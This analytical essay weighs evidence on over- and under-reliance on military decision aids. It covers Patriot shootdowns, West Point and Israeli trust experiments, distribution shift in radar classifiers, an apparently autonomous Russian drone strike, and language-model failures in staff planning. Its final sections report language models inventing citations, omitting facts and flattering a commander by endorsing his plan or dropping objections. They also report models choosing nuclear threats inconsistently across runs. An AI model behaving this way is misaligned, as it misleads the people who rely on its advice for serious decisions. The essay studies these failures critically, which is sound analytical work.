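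Defense One (2026) described the result as cadets being less likely to trust a mistaken chatbot. The adviser in the experiment was an algorithm that labeled aircraft, and nobody conversed with it, so the result is little evidence of how cadets would treat a language model.

The study is much less informative about under-reliance. It reports algorithm aversion in 44.4 percent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 percent of the public's. Only about half of the advice was right, so taken literally, these figures would mean that both groups rejected roughly nine out of ten correct suggestions. More likely, the count includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The analysis can't have excluded many rounds in which the person and the algorithm already agreed, because it covers 1,592 of the public's easier rounds with AI advice, and the design should have produced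 about 1,560 (702 people × 5 rounds × 4 of the 9 conditions). Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may have kept their first answer because they were confident in it.

The cadets switched in 14 percent of advised rounds, compared with 23 percent for the public. Without a usable figure for U, we can't tell whether the cadets judged advice better or were just less willing to switch.

They were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77 percent of aircraft in the practice rounds, compared with 52 percent for the public group, which is about chance. Someone who can see that an aircraft is friendly has good reason to ignore advice that it is hostile. The estimates adjust for practice scores, but five rounds measure a person's skill only roughly.

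Kahn and colleagues see another sign of calibrated trust in how the cadets responded to the adviser's description. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser was well tested, while the description barely affected the public group. Relying on the description is sensible when people have nothing else to go on. In this experiment, though, the well-tested adviser was wrong as often as the untested one, so the cadets were trusting a description that did not reflect the adviser's accuracy.

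Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' lower over-reliance, but they say they can't prove it. The cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point. They are American, while the public group came from nine countries and answered in 2022, when AI was less familiar. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. Neither AI background nor trust in AI predicted who followed wrong advice. This counts against the idea that AI education made the difference, but the researchers tested only for a straight-line relationship and could have missed a curve like the earlier one.

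The experiment also tested only errors of commission. Participants always gave an answer before the algorithm did, so nobody could make an error of omission like the one officials described at Central Command.

### Strike approvals in Israel, shooting decisions in Australia

The largest experiment with military participants points toward aversion to AI advice. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tested a replica of a real AI targeting aid in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion," especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

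Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than from the AI system. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He found no evidence of automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

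Comparing how often officers accept advice from humans and from AI doesn't show how often they over-rely on either. If officers approved 80 percent of the strikes that human analysts recommended and 70 percent of those that software recommended, they would look averse to the software, but they might still be approving most of its mistakes. Closing the gap might not be an improvement, because a detailed explanation could also make a wrong recommendation more persuasive. According to the abstract, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations. That is encouraging, but it matters more whether participants then rejected more of the bad recommendations.

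The finding seems to conflict with the disputed reports that Israeli officers approved each Lavender suggestion in about 20 seconds, but both could be true. The University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes an experimental survey with simulated decisions, and survey participants don't have a commander waiting for thousands of approvals.

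Skepticism about each recommendation also doesn't guarantee fewer strikes. Shereshevsky gives the example of human analysts who find 100 legitimate targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. Even if officers rejected 90% of its suggestions, they would approve about 1,825 a year.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, an Australian team including Dobos and Boshuijzen-van Burken simulated the act of firing more closely. They had 81 trainee officers play a gunner operating a remote weapon to protect a patrol. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, carrying a weapon or something harmless such as a camera or phone. Trainees could click a mouse to shoot but had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those of a commercial object-recognition program, and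 some of the labels were wrong.

The labels had no detectable effect on how often the trainees made bad decisions, whether the labels were correct or wrong. The experiment could easily have missed an effect of a few percentage points, because it covered only 972 decisions by 81 people. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, the team's longer report (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues), limits the conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident about what they can see for themselves.

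### How close is this to a Patriot crew?

Patriot's crews could not see their targets, which is one of several differences between these experiments and the 2003 war.

| | Cadets in the easier West Point rounds | Crew that shot down the Tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence apart from the advice | A picture of the aircraft | Track data and a failed IFF query |
| Share of advice that was wrong | About half | Unknown, but much lower in a heavy missile attack |
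| Time to decide | Seconds | About a minute |
| Cost of rejecting right advice | None | The crew might die |
| What they had heard about the system | One sentence on how well tested it was | Training that taught them to trust it |

Two of these differences probably make the experiments understate over-reliance. People have less need to depend on advice they can check against a picture, and little reason to trust advice that is wrong half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A good system may therefore be harder to supervise than the poor one in the experiment, because its users rarely see it fail.

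The effect of higher stakes is harder to predict. Cadets earned a bonus worth 0.1 percent of their course points for finishing the survey, however well they answered. Research on algorithm aversion suggests that people become warier of machines as a decision gets more serious, and the Israeli results fit that pattern. But the people at risk in the Israeli scenarios were bystanders, so rejecting the advice was the cautious choice. None of these experiments put participants in the position of a Patriot crew that believes a missile is coming at its own radar, where accepting the label can feel like the cautious choice.

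It is unclear whether the cadets or the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado faced more time pressure. The cadets had less time, but nobody was in danger, and the cadets could take in the whole problem at a glance.

### Do the results contradict the Patriot story?

The experiments are good evidence against the claim that military personnel will accept whatever advice a computer gives them, which Shereshevsky says legal and ethical scholars often assume without evidence. The cadets rejected most of the wrong advice they could check, and the Australian trainees seem to have ignored their labels.

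Hawley and the British board blamed over-trust in Patriot on the way the Army had trained its crews. They did not claim that soldiers are naturally gullible. A survey of individuals, each deciding alone and free to disagree, does not test their explanation. Kahn and colleagues similarly write that procedures requiring personnel to trust an algorithm too much could cause harm even if no individual operator were biased.

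To tell whether Patriot crews were more trusting than the West Point cadets, we would need to know how many friendly aircraft the crews saw labeled as missiles, a number the Army has never published. The cadets accepted wrong advice about one time in 12. If crews in Iraq saw a dozen false missile labels and fired only on the Tornado, they were about as skeptical as the cadets, and the main problem was the number of false labels. If they saw only two or three, they were far more trusting.

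## How do learned classifiers fail differently from rule-based ones?

The number of false labels a crew has to catch depends mostly on the software that produces them. Engineers wrote Patriot's criteria by hand, while newer recognition software usually relies on a learned classifier, which assigns labels using patterns fitted to training examples. Patriot's history fits poorly with the claim that people can foresee how written rules will fail but not how learned ones will. The two kinds of software do fail differently, though, and a toy example shows where the differences start.

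### One track, two classifiers

Suppose a battery has to tell incoming missiles from friendly jets. (The numbers in this example are invented.) One engineer writes a rule that labels a track as a hostile missile if it is faster than 400 knots, below 20,000 feet, and on a path that will pass within two miles of the battery.

A second engineer collects recorded tracks, half of them missiles and half friendly jets, and has a computer fit a formula to them. The formula measures how far a track lies past each of the same three limits, multiplies each distance by a weight, and adds the results to get a total, *z*. It then converts *z* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−*z*). The computer adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the known labels as closely as possible. A track exactly on all three limits gets a probability of 50 percent.

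Now a friendly jet descends toward a runway behind the battery.

| Measurement | The jet's track | Written rule | Learned formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 420 knots | Over 400, so yes | 0.2 hundred knots over × 4 = 0.80 |
| Altitude | 18,000 feet | Under 20,000, so yes | 0.2 ten-thousands of feet under × 3.2 = 0.64 |
| Closest point of its path | 1 mile | Within 2, so yes | 1 mile inside × 1.5 = 1.50 |
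| Result | | Hostile missile | *z* = 2.94, or 95 percent hostile |

Both classifiers are wrong. If the jet slows to 395 knots, the rule drops the missile label, while the learned score falls only to 87 percent. The score gives a crew more information because it shows that a small change in speed changed the evidence only slightly. But if the software raises an alarm only above 90 percent, the 25-knot slowdown turns off the alarm in both systems.

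Tracks unlike the training data are a bigger problem. Suppose the second engineer had no examples faster than 500 knots, and a friendly jet dives straight at the battery at 650 knots, passing through 5,000 feet. The formula gives it a score above 99.9999 percent, far higher than before, despite having no data on tracks that fast. The rule mislabels this jet too, but it doesn't produce a score that makes the wrong label look nearly certain.

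A person can understand a formula with three weights by reading it. A modern image classifier has millions of weights and works from pixels instead of quantities that an engineer chose, so reading the weights reveals very little about what it responds to.

### When only the mix of tracks changes

Call the conditions behind the training data *P* and the conditions in use *Q*. Each is a probability distribution over pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is what the radar measures and *y* is the true class. A classifier *h* then has two error rates:

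- error under *P* = the probability that *h*(*x*) ≠ *y* for a track drawn from *P*;
- error under *Q* = the same probability for a track drawn from *Q*.

Developers usually set aside some of the data they collected and test the classifier on it. This estimates the error under *P*, but the crew experiences the error under *Q*. The difference between the two distributions is called *distribution shift*. It can also affect written rules, for which *P* represents the conditions the engineers had in mind.

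The easiest case is a *label shift*. As *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines it, the frequencies of the classes change, but the inputs within each class keep the same distribution. There may be fewer missiles, for example, but missiles still look like missiles and jets like jets. The new error rate then follows from the old test results:

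error = (hostile share × miss rate) + (friendly share × false-alarm rate)

If a classifier misses 2 percent of missiles and mislabels 10 percent of jets, its overall error rate is 6 percent when half the tracks are hostile and 9.9 percent when 1 percent are. Calculating this change requires no new data.

The same reasoning corrects an individual score. Suppose the 95 percent score is *calibrated*, meaning that 95 percent of tracks with that score are hostile when the mix of tracks matches the training data. Those are odds of 19 to 1. Half the training tracks were hostile, so the odds were 1 to 1 before the measurements, which multiplied them by 19. Where only 1 percent of tracks are hostile, the odds start at 1 to 99. Multiplying by 19 gives 19 to 99, so the probability that the track is hostile is 19 ÷ (19 + 99), or about 16 percent.

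| Share of tracks that are hostile | Corrected meaning of a 95 percent score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

Where only 1 percent of tracks are hostile, the crew would need an uncorrected score of about 99.95 percent to be 95 percent sure that a track is hostile. The same effect made Patriot's missile labels less trustworthy in Iraq, where friendly flights vastly outnumbered missiles. An officer who sees a confidence score of 0.94, as in the earlier Australian scenario, can't interpret it without knowing the mix of targets it is based on.

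The correction also needs the new share of hostile tracks, which can be estimated from the alarm rate. If a classifier flags 98 percent of missiles and 2 percent of jets, and it flags 3 percent of all tracks, then about 1 percent of the tracks are hostile. But the enemy decides when to fire, so that share might be near zero for a week and then exceed half within a minute. A correction based on the quiet week would then give the crew reason to doubt a real salvo.

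### When the inputs change

The correction fails if missiles or jets look different from those in the training data. The factor of 19 came from comparing the track with that data. If an ally brings a new type of aircraft, or a jammer distorts the radar return, nobody knows how often each class produces such a measurement. The calculation would still give a percentage, but there would be no reason to believe it.

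Brookings cites Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, who wants militaries to distinguish failures they know to expect from those they don't. Failures caused by a different mix of familiar aircraft are mostly the expected kind, since planners can at least calculate the mix's effects. A new jammer may cause failures that planners don't know to expect.

Most of the public evidence on radar recognition under changed conditions concerns ground vehicles. It comes from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture of the ground from an aircraft or satellite. These images differ from Patriot's tracks of moving objects, so the numbers below don't carry over directly to air defense. They do show that a classifier with a good test score can perform much worse when conditions change.

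For decades the standard test was MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles that the U.S. military collected in the 1990s. Modern networks classify about 99 percent of them correctly. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test made of radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Random guessing would score 2.5 percent on it. The researchers trained ten models and changed one condition at a time.

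| What changes | Training images | Test images | Accuracy of the ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All conditions | All conditions | 76–96% |
| Scene | Sandstone and bare soil | City, factory and woodland | 13–34% |
| Angle at which the radar looks down | 15° | 30°, 45° and 60° | 22–43% |
| Direction the vehicle faces | 0–60° | 60–360° | 15–29% |
| Radar frequency band | X | Ku | 61–89% |
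| Polarization of the radar waves | One combination | The other three | 49–85% |

The models performed much better in a new frequency band than in a new scene or at a new viewing angle. The ranking also changed, so a military that bought the model with the best score under matched conditions would not have got the best one for new scenes. That model scored 96.4 percent under matched conditions but only 19.5 percent in new scenes, where it ranked fifth of the ten. The best model in new scenes scored 33.6 percent there and had ranked fifth under matched conditions.

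*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026), a single-author preprint, offers a partial explanation. Shaya blanked out the vehicle in every image, trained a network on what was left, and tested it on images altered in the same way. The network still identified 73.3 percent of the MSTAR vehicles and 63.3 percent of those in the newer set, because the ground around a vehicle indicated which one had been parked there.

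With the full images, his network scored 96.8 percent on unused pictures from the training scenes and 22.8 percent in new scenes. Both figures come from the same training set, so a shortage of training images can't explain the fall. When he trained and tested the network on the vehicle alone, its accuracy in new scenes rose to 30.8 percent. That is still low, so the background was only part of the problem.

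A larger and more relevant training set did not solve the problem in Shaya's test. He used a model that other researchers had already trained on about 180,000 SAR images, and it scored 16.8 percent in new scenes. With the vehicles blanked out, it did four to six points better than his first network, which suggests that it relied on the background even more. He tested only one such model with one training recipe, so another might do better.

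A learned classifier's behavior also depends on chance in training. Researchers at U.S. Navy and Air Force laboratories trained 50 copies of a network on simulated radar images, varying only the random starting weights (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*). The copies' accuracy ranged from 88 to 97 percent on simulated images like those in training, but from 10.5 to 95.6 percent on real images taken from a steeper angle. The real set had only 114 images of two vehicle types, which exaggerates the extremes, but the spread is still very large. Two networks trained on the same data, with nearly the same test score, may therefore give different answers to the same measurements, while two Patriot batteries with the same rules will not.

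### Can software flag an unfamiliar input?

An ordinary classifier has no output for "none of these." It divides its probability among the classes it was trained on, so it labels a new type of aircraft as one of those classes. *Open-set recognition* aims to label known classes correctly and assign everything else to an extra class called "unknown." *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) sets this goal for identifying drones by their radio signals. This is hard, according to *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), because unknown inputs vary so widely that nobody can supply examples of them all.

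*Revolution of Wireless Signal Recognition for 6G* (2025), a survey, describes a classifier that detected 95.5 percent of unknown radio signals when they were stronger than the background noise, and kept 86 percent accuracy on known ones. The 86 percent may matter more to a crew, because if unknown signals are rare and the classifier's errors on known signals include even a few where it labels them unknown, most of the "unknown" warnings will be false.

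Rainey and colleagues tested a way to warn that the classifier is about to be wrong, which is closer to what a military needs. Their network turns each image into a list of 256 numbers before choosing a label. A detector compares that list with the lists for the training images and flags the image if even the nearest one is unusually far away. They set the threshold to flag about 1 percent of familiar images, then examined four of the 50 copies closely.

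| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without the noise added in training | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, from similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, from a steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects, and random noise | 100% | No correct answer exists |

The detector flagged every photograph and every patch of noise, but air-defense crews worry about other mistakes. For three of the four copies, it also flagged most of the simulated images, although the network classified nearly all of them correctly. Rainey and colleagues conclude that such a detector can't replace a measure of accuracy.

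Their results are a little more encouraging than that conclusion suggests. On the real images from similar angles, all four copies were wrong more often on flagged images than on unflagged ones, but the flags were a weak warning. The least accurate copy made 417 mistakes on this set, 223 of them unflagged, and it also flagged 212 images that it had classified correctly. An operator who double-checked every flagged image would spend about half the effort on correct labels and still miss more than half the wrong ones.

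Disagreement between copies might be a better warning, since they behaved so differently on the steeper images. Rainey and colleagues did not test this, and copies trained on the same data may all make the same mistake.

### Written rules surprised people too

Kramer (2026) writes in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a New York Times investigation, that a person writes the steps in traditional software, while a learned system derives its own from data, so "no one can fully predict what it might do." This is correct, but it makes traditional software sound more predictable than it has been in practice.

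Patriot's criteria were readable, but that did not help the crew that shot down the Tornado, because nobody had warned them about the known fault. A soldier who sees only the label cannot tell how the classifier reached it, whether the classifier uses readable rules or millions of weights.

Knowing the criteria wouldn't have helped in the F/A-18 case either, if Hawley is right that the radar reported a missile that did not exist. A classification rule can work as written and still give a wrong answer if its measurements are false.

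Rule-based classifiers also suffer from distribution shift. Patriot's engineers wrote their criteria for one distribution, *P*, and crews in Iraq used them under a very different one, *Q*. Because both kinds of classifier are brittle in this way, the useful differences between them are in what people can do about it.

### Inspection, testing, repair and retraining

Learned classifiers are harder to inspect than rule-based ones. After the Tornado shootdown, British investigators could trace the aircraft's label to particular criteria and say what was wrong with them. With a learned classifier, investigators can replay the track and get the same score, but to learn why, they have to run experiments like Shaya's with blanked-out vehicles, because no single weight in the network means "this is sandstone, so it is probably vehicle 12."

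People can also argue about readable rules before a battle. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes how an Aegis ship's doctrine review board, a group of officers and senior enlisted sailors, goes over the coming mission before each deployment and prepares packages of settings that the captain can activate. Such a board could not usefully review a network's weights, but it could review where and how developers had tested the network and restrict its use to similar conditions.

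Shaya proposes a restriction of this kind. A radar operator always knows the angle from which an image was taken, so the system can compare it with the angles in the training library. If the gap is too large, the system passes the image to an analyst. In his tests, average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. The restriction would add a written rule around the learned classifier without requiring a better network. It would not help with changes that nobody measures, such as an unfamiliar jammer.

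*Testing.* Testers can target the weak points of a written rule because they know its limits. For the toy rule, they would test tracks at 399 and 401 knots, and combinations of all three limits. A complicated system like Patriot has far too many combinations to test them all, but testers can at least start from a list of its limits. Nobody has listed the boundaries of a learned image classifier, so testers have to sample conditions and hope they have chosen the relevant ones.

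Developers can also easily make such a test too lenient. Pictures of the same vehicle from nearly the same direction are almost duplicates, so if a developer divides them at random between training and testing, a classifier can score well by memorizing the training pictures. The results above suggest reserving whole scenes and angles for testing, and training several copies of the classifier to see whether they behave alike.

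Suppose the first engineer repairs the toy rule by raising its speed limit from 400 to 450 knots. The landing jet is now safe, and the rule's answers change only for tracks between those speeds. She can tell the commander exactly which missiles will no longer get a label, because they are the ones in that range.

Retraining a learned classifier to recognize some targets better can make it worse at recognizing others. Shaya trained a network on images of all 40 vehicle types taken from 15 degrees, and it identified 22.4 percent of them correctly from 60 degrees. He then retrained it with 60-degree images of 30 of the types, keeping the number of images per type the same. Its accuracy rose to 68.6 percent on those 30 types but fell to 9.0 percent on the other ten. Average accuracy across all 40 types rose from 22 to about 54 percent, so a tester who looked only at the average would conclude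 that the retraining had worked.

The network now labeled 89.5 percent of the images of the ten neglected types as one of the other 30, compared with the 75 percent expected from random guessing. Shaya thinks the network had learned to associate the look of a 60-degree image with the types it was trained on from that angle. He calls these errors confident misidentifications, but he reports only which labels the network chose, not their scores.

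For air defense, the analogy would be a classifier that retraining has made better at identifying most allied aircraft but worse at identifying a few. After each retraining, testers would need to repeat the old tests for every aircraft type, even those nobody had complained about. Feldman and colleagues add that engineers who adapt an existing model to a new task often change only a small part of it, so weaknesses in the original probably survive. They want weapons to record the inputs behind each recommendation and trace learned behavior back to its training data, which would help investigators decide what to fix.

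Written rules are easy to repair, but that helps only if someone repairs them, and nobody had corrected Patriot's known fault before the 2003 war. A military that collected new data every week and retrained promptly could well end up with a safer classifier than one that left a mistake in its written rules for years.

### The Zaporizhzhia drone

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone flew toward a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, in southeastern Ukraine. It hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer reports that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the gas station and its software then chose what to hit, most likely propane tanks. A researcher at CSIS told him it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

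Nobody observed the software making its choice, so investigators inferred it from the flight and the wreckage. The drones carried cameras but no antennas, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. This suggests that no pilot was steering by radio, but a drone flying to preset coordinates might look the same. Stronger evidence came from a Jetson Orin found inside, a minicomputer that Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. Its contents were not encrypted, so investigators could read the terrain images it used to navigate. They could also read code that, they said, showed what kinds of object it had been trained to attack, and a drone that only flies to fixed coordinates would not need such code.

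Ukrainian analysts had reasoned the same way before. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defense minister, examined an earlier Molniya that carried only a camera and a computer and thought it might point to growing autonomy. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* makes a stronger argument about another Russian drone, the V2U, than hardware alone could support, because it combines the missing communication parts with observed behavior in battle, including target selection without an operator.

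The evidence that the Zaporizhzhia strike was autonomous is fairly strong but has gaps. It relies on officials and experts from one side of the war. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article, whose reporters photographed the computers from two other drones. The list of objects also shows what the software could look for, but not what it detected in the last seconds.

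It is even less clear that the classifier made a mistake. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear the building on its approach. That sounds like a navigation failure, and a drone flying to fixed coordinates might have hit the same wall. Even if the software had recognized a propane tank perfectly, it would have attacked a gas station in a city, because someone had decided to put propane tanks on the list and send the drone there.

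A Ukrainian drone expert told Kramer that the drone's makers had trained it "in virtual reality." The radar results give reason to worry about this. When Rainey and colleagues trained networks on plain simulated images, the networks classified only 11 to 26 percent of real ones correctly. Adding heavy random noise during training raised that to between 73 and 92 percent, but the researchers chose the amount of noise using those same real images. So training in simulation can work, but developers need real data to check whether it has. Russia's developers may have treated the strikes on Zaporizhzhia as that test, since Ukrainian officials say Russia had been trying out autonomous drones there since May.

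Investigators could read this drone's target list as easily as a written rule, but the list doesn't show what the software would mistake for a propane tank. They could read it only because nobody had encrypted it. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* notes that a drone that chooses its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that only follows a target its pilot picked. A treaty that allowed one and banned the other would depend on evidence like the target list, which is usually recovered after a strike.

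Tom's Hardware reports that people in Zaporizhzhia are trying to cause distribution shift by propping plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. There is no public evidence yet of whether this works, and if it does, Russia can photograph the sheeting and add the images to its training data.

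## What failures do language models add?

A learned classifier can only choose from a fixed list of labels, but a language model, which is trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, can write any sentence. This makes it useful in a headquarters, where much of the work is reading and writing, but also lets it make errors that a radar console could not.

### What a headquarters does with one

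Staff officers turn many documents into a few pages that a commander can act on. Wood and colleagues note that companies advertise language models for writing briefings and drafting reports, and that Palantir's MetaConstellation lets users ask questions in plain English. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes COA-GPT, a research system that takes mission information and within seconds drafts courses of action, the alternative plans a commander chooses from. A model can also rank those plans. Google's Gemini is already part of the Pentagon's GenAI.mil suite, according to Small Wars Journal.

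*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models on mission analysis, the step in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a plan. For each of ten invented crises, a model received ten to twelve documents, such as orders, intelligence summaries and legal annexes, and had to write a brief of at most 3,000 words. Another language model graded the briefs against 1,257 pass-or-fail items written by experts. The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right. No human staff wrote briefs for comparison, so we can't tell whether people would have done better.

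Patriot's label for a track depends on the radar data and the engineers' criteria. A language model's answer depends on more things:

answer = *g*(documents, wording of the request, earlier conversation, chance)

A language model's answer depends partly on chance, because the software usually picks each next word at random from several likely ones. When the question is what the evidence shows, the answer should depend only on the evidence. In several of the failures below, something else changed the answer.

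### Complacency and lost skill

Hawley and other air-defense researchers would have recognized two of the problems. The first is complacency. Defense One reports that Wharton researchers found people spending less and less time checking language models' output, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender."

The second failure is lost skill. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues estimate that a planning team needs a week or more to write a mission analysis. Letting a model write the first draft saves much of that time, but it also gives officers less practice at reading the documents and working out what matters. A planner might edit forty drafts in a year without writing one. Kahn points out that such systems are partly designed to take over mental work, so some loss of practice may be acceptable, as long as planners can still tell a good draft from a bad one.

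These old problems are more serious with language models because the models' mistakes were mostly omissions. Of the required points that the briefs missed, 60 percent were plain omissions, under 2 percent were incorrect or unsupported statements, and the researchers' keyword method could not classify another 28 percent. One brief by Claude Opus 5 cited the same table three times. The table named seven partner governments, but the brief mentioned only "willing regional partners." An officer could notice the missing names only by reading the table.

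### Invented facts in fluent prose

A model trained to produce likely text can produce a false statement that looks just like a true one. A defense essay in Wavell Room (2025) explains that when a model cites a source that doesn't exist, it has written a probable-looking citation. If a planner asks how much weight a bridge can carry and none of the documents say, the model may answer "60 tons, according to the 2024 engineer survey," although nobody did a survey. Patriot's radar could also report a missile that didn't exist, but it couldn't make up a source to support the report.

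A related mistake is reporting a rumor as fact. MA-Bench included traps for this, such as reports marked as unconfirmed in the documents. In the part of the brief that lists known facts, the models fell into 44 percent of the traps. They made about four of the listed mistakes per brief, and GPT-6 Astra made the fewest, at 3.1.

Those rates may be too high. Four human planners also graded a sample of the briefs, and a majority of them agreed on 42 verdicts about traps. The planners found mistakes in about seven of the 42, while the model that did the grading found mistakes in about 19 of the 42. The researchers blame the difference on confusingly worded items, some of which they corrected before the main test.

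By contrast, the true rate of invented facts may be higher than the rate measured in the test. The grading model did not have the source documents, so it could detect an invented survey only if one of the experts' items happened to cover it.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real wars. The models' decisions became much worse when the researchers removed between 20 and 80 percent of the tactical information. The paper also reports that small models, the kind that can run on a device in the field, broke the laws of war at rates approaching 70 percent. A headquarters with a good connection can use a bigger model, but some military assistants are built for use offline, including MilChat, which is based on a small model called Qwen-7B.

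### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to agree with the user's stated or implied view. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions for it: the user gives a cue that invites agreement, the model shifts its answer toward that cue, and it gives up independent judgment to do so. A model that endorses a good plan for good reasons may meet the first two conditions but not the third, so its agreement isn't sycophantic.

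*Digital Yes-Men* (Kwik, 2025) examines sycophancy in military targeting and planning. The Asser Institute's 2025 summary of the article traces sycophancy to training, because people mostly write to each other agreeably and the people who rate a model's answers prefer those that match their own beliefs. In Kwik's example, a model tells an officer that a target is clear of civilians when a family has just moved in to shelter from the bombing.

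Suppose a colonel tells a language model that he favors the northern route and asks it to check his reasoning. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists several forms of sycophancy. The model might endorse the route outright, or match the colonel's certainty when the evidence is thin. It might object correctly at first, then drop the objection when he repeats himself without new evidence. Or it might leave out the report of a washed-out bridge. The colonel would find that last form hardest to catch, because it looks like any other omission.

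Patriot could mislead its crew, but the commander's opinion was not one of its inputs, so the same track data produced the same label whether the commander expected a missile or a friendly jet. On USS Vincennes, Aegis kept recording the airliner's climb while a sailor announced that it was descending, so anyone could have checked the crew's belief against the data. People could build their expectations into these systems only beforehand, through settings and standing orders, such as the order that made every track from Iran an assumed enemy.

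A commander's expectations can bias a language model's answer through the wording of the question. If the captain of Vincennes had asked a model why the F-14 was descending, he would have been wrong on two points, because the aircraft was an airliner and it was climbing. A sycophantic model might have accepted both errors and explained the descent. Commanders usually know to watch for human yes-men, but they may not expect a computer to behave like one.

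Sycophancy makes a model's approval less informative. Suppose half of a commander's plans have a serious flaw, and the model approves plans at the rates below. (All the rates are invented.)

| | Commander asks neutrally | Commander first says he likes the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Model approves a sound plan | 90% | 97% |
| Model approves a flawed plan | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that an approved plan is sound | 75% | 58% |
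| Chance that a rejected plan is flawed | 88% | 91% |

After the commander reveals his preference, the model's approval is little more reliable than chance, but an objection is slightly stronger evidence than it was before. He therefore has good reason to consult the model before giving his opinion, and to take an objection seriously if he has already given it.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured how one-sided a chatbot's advice is. Their 1,500 participants said which way they were leaning on decisions such as how to invest or how much to give away, and most then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the gap grew to 59 points. They also sent standard opening messages to 54 other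 models and found that the chatbot without this instruction was about as sycophantic as the average model.

A change of instructions doubled the gap, so sycophancy is less fixed than the Wavell Room essay implies by calling it a feature of the software's architecture. Whoever writes the standing instructions for a headquarters assistant can probably make it considerably more or less agreeable.

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, criticize research on sycophancy for not examining how people perceive the answers. Conlon and Schwardmann partly address this by checking their automated ratings against those of human assistants. But their participants were not officers, and Kwik's argument is theoretical, so we still don't know how often a military staff would get sycophantic advice.

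### Different answers to the same question

Two planners might separately ask the same model whether to reinforce an outpost. One gets a yes and the other a no, and each reports the answer as the model's recommendation.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to choose among courses of action in nuclear-policy scenarios. Each model answered every question five times, with the options shuffled each time. On questions about escalating a crisis, models gave the same answer all five times in only 43 percent of cases. The figure ranged from 25 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24 percent of these questions, a model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in some runs but not in others.

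The answers weren't necessarily close to random. If a model gives its most common answer 84 percent of the time, the chance of getting that answer five times in a row is 0.84⁵, or about 42 percent. But an officer who asks only once has a 16 percent chance of getting a different answer, and nothing in the text will show that it is unusual.

Engineers can set a model to choose the most likely word every time, which makes its answers repeat more reliably. That would hide cases where other words were almost as likely, and a model can still give bad answers consistently. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, but it chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

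Wording can also affect a model's choices. DeepSeek chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 8.3 percentage points more often when Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as an option. Those sentences changed the situation as well as the wording, so a different answer might be reasonable.

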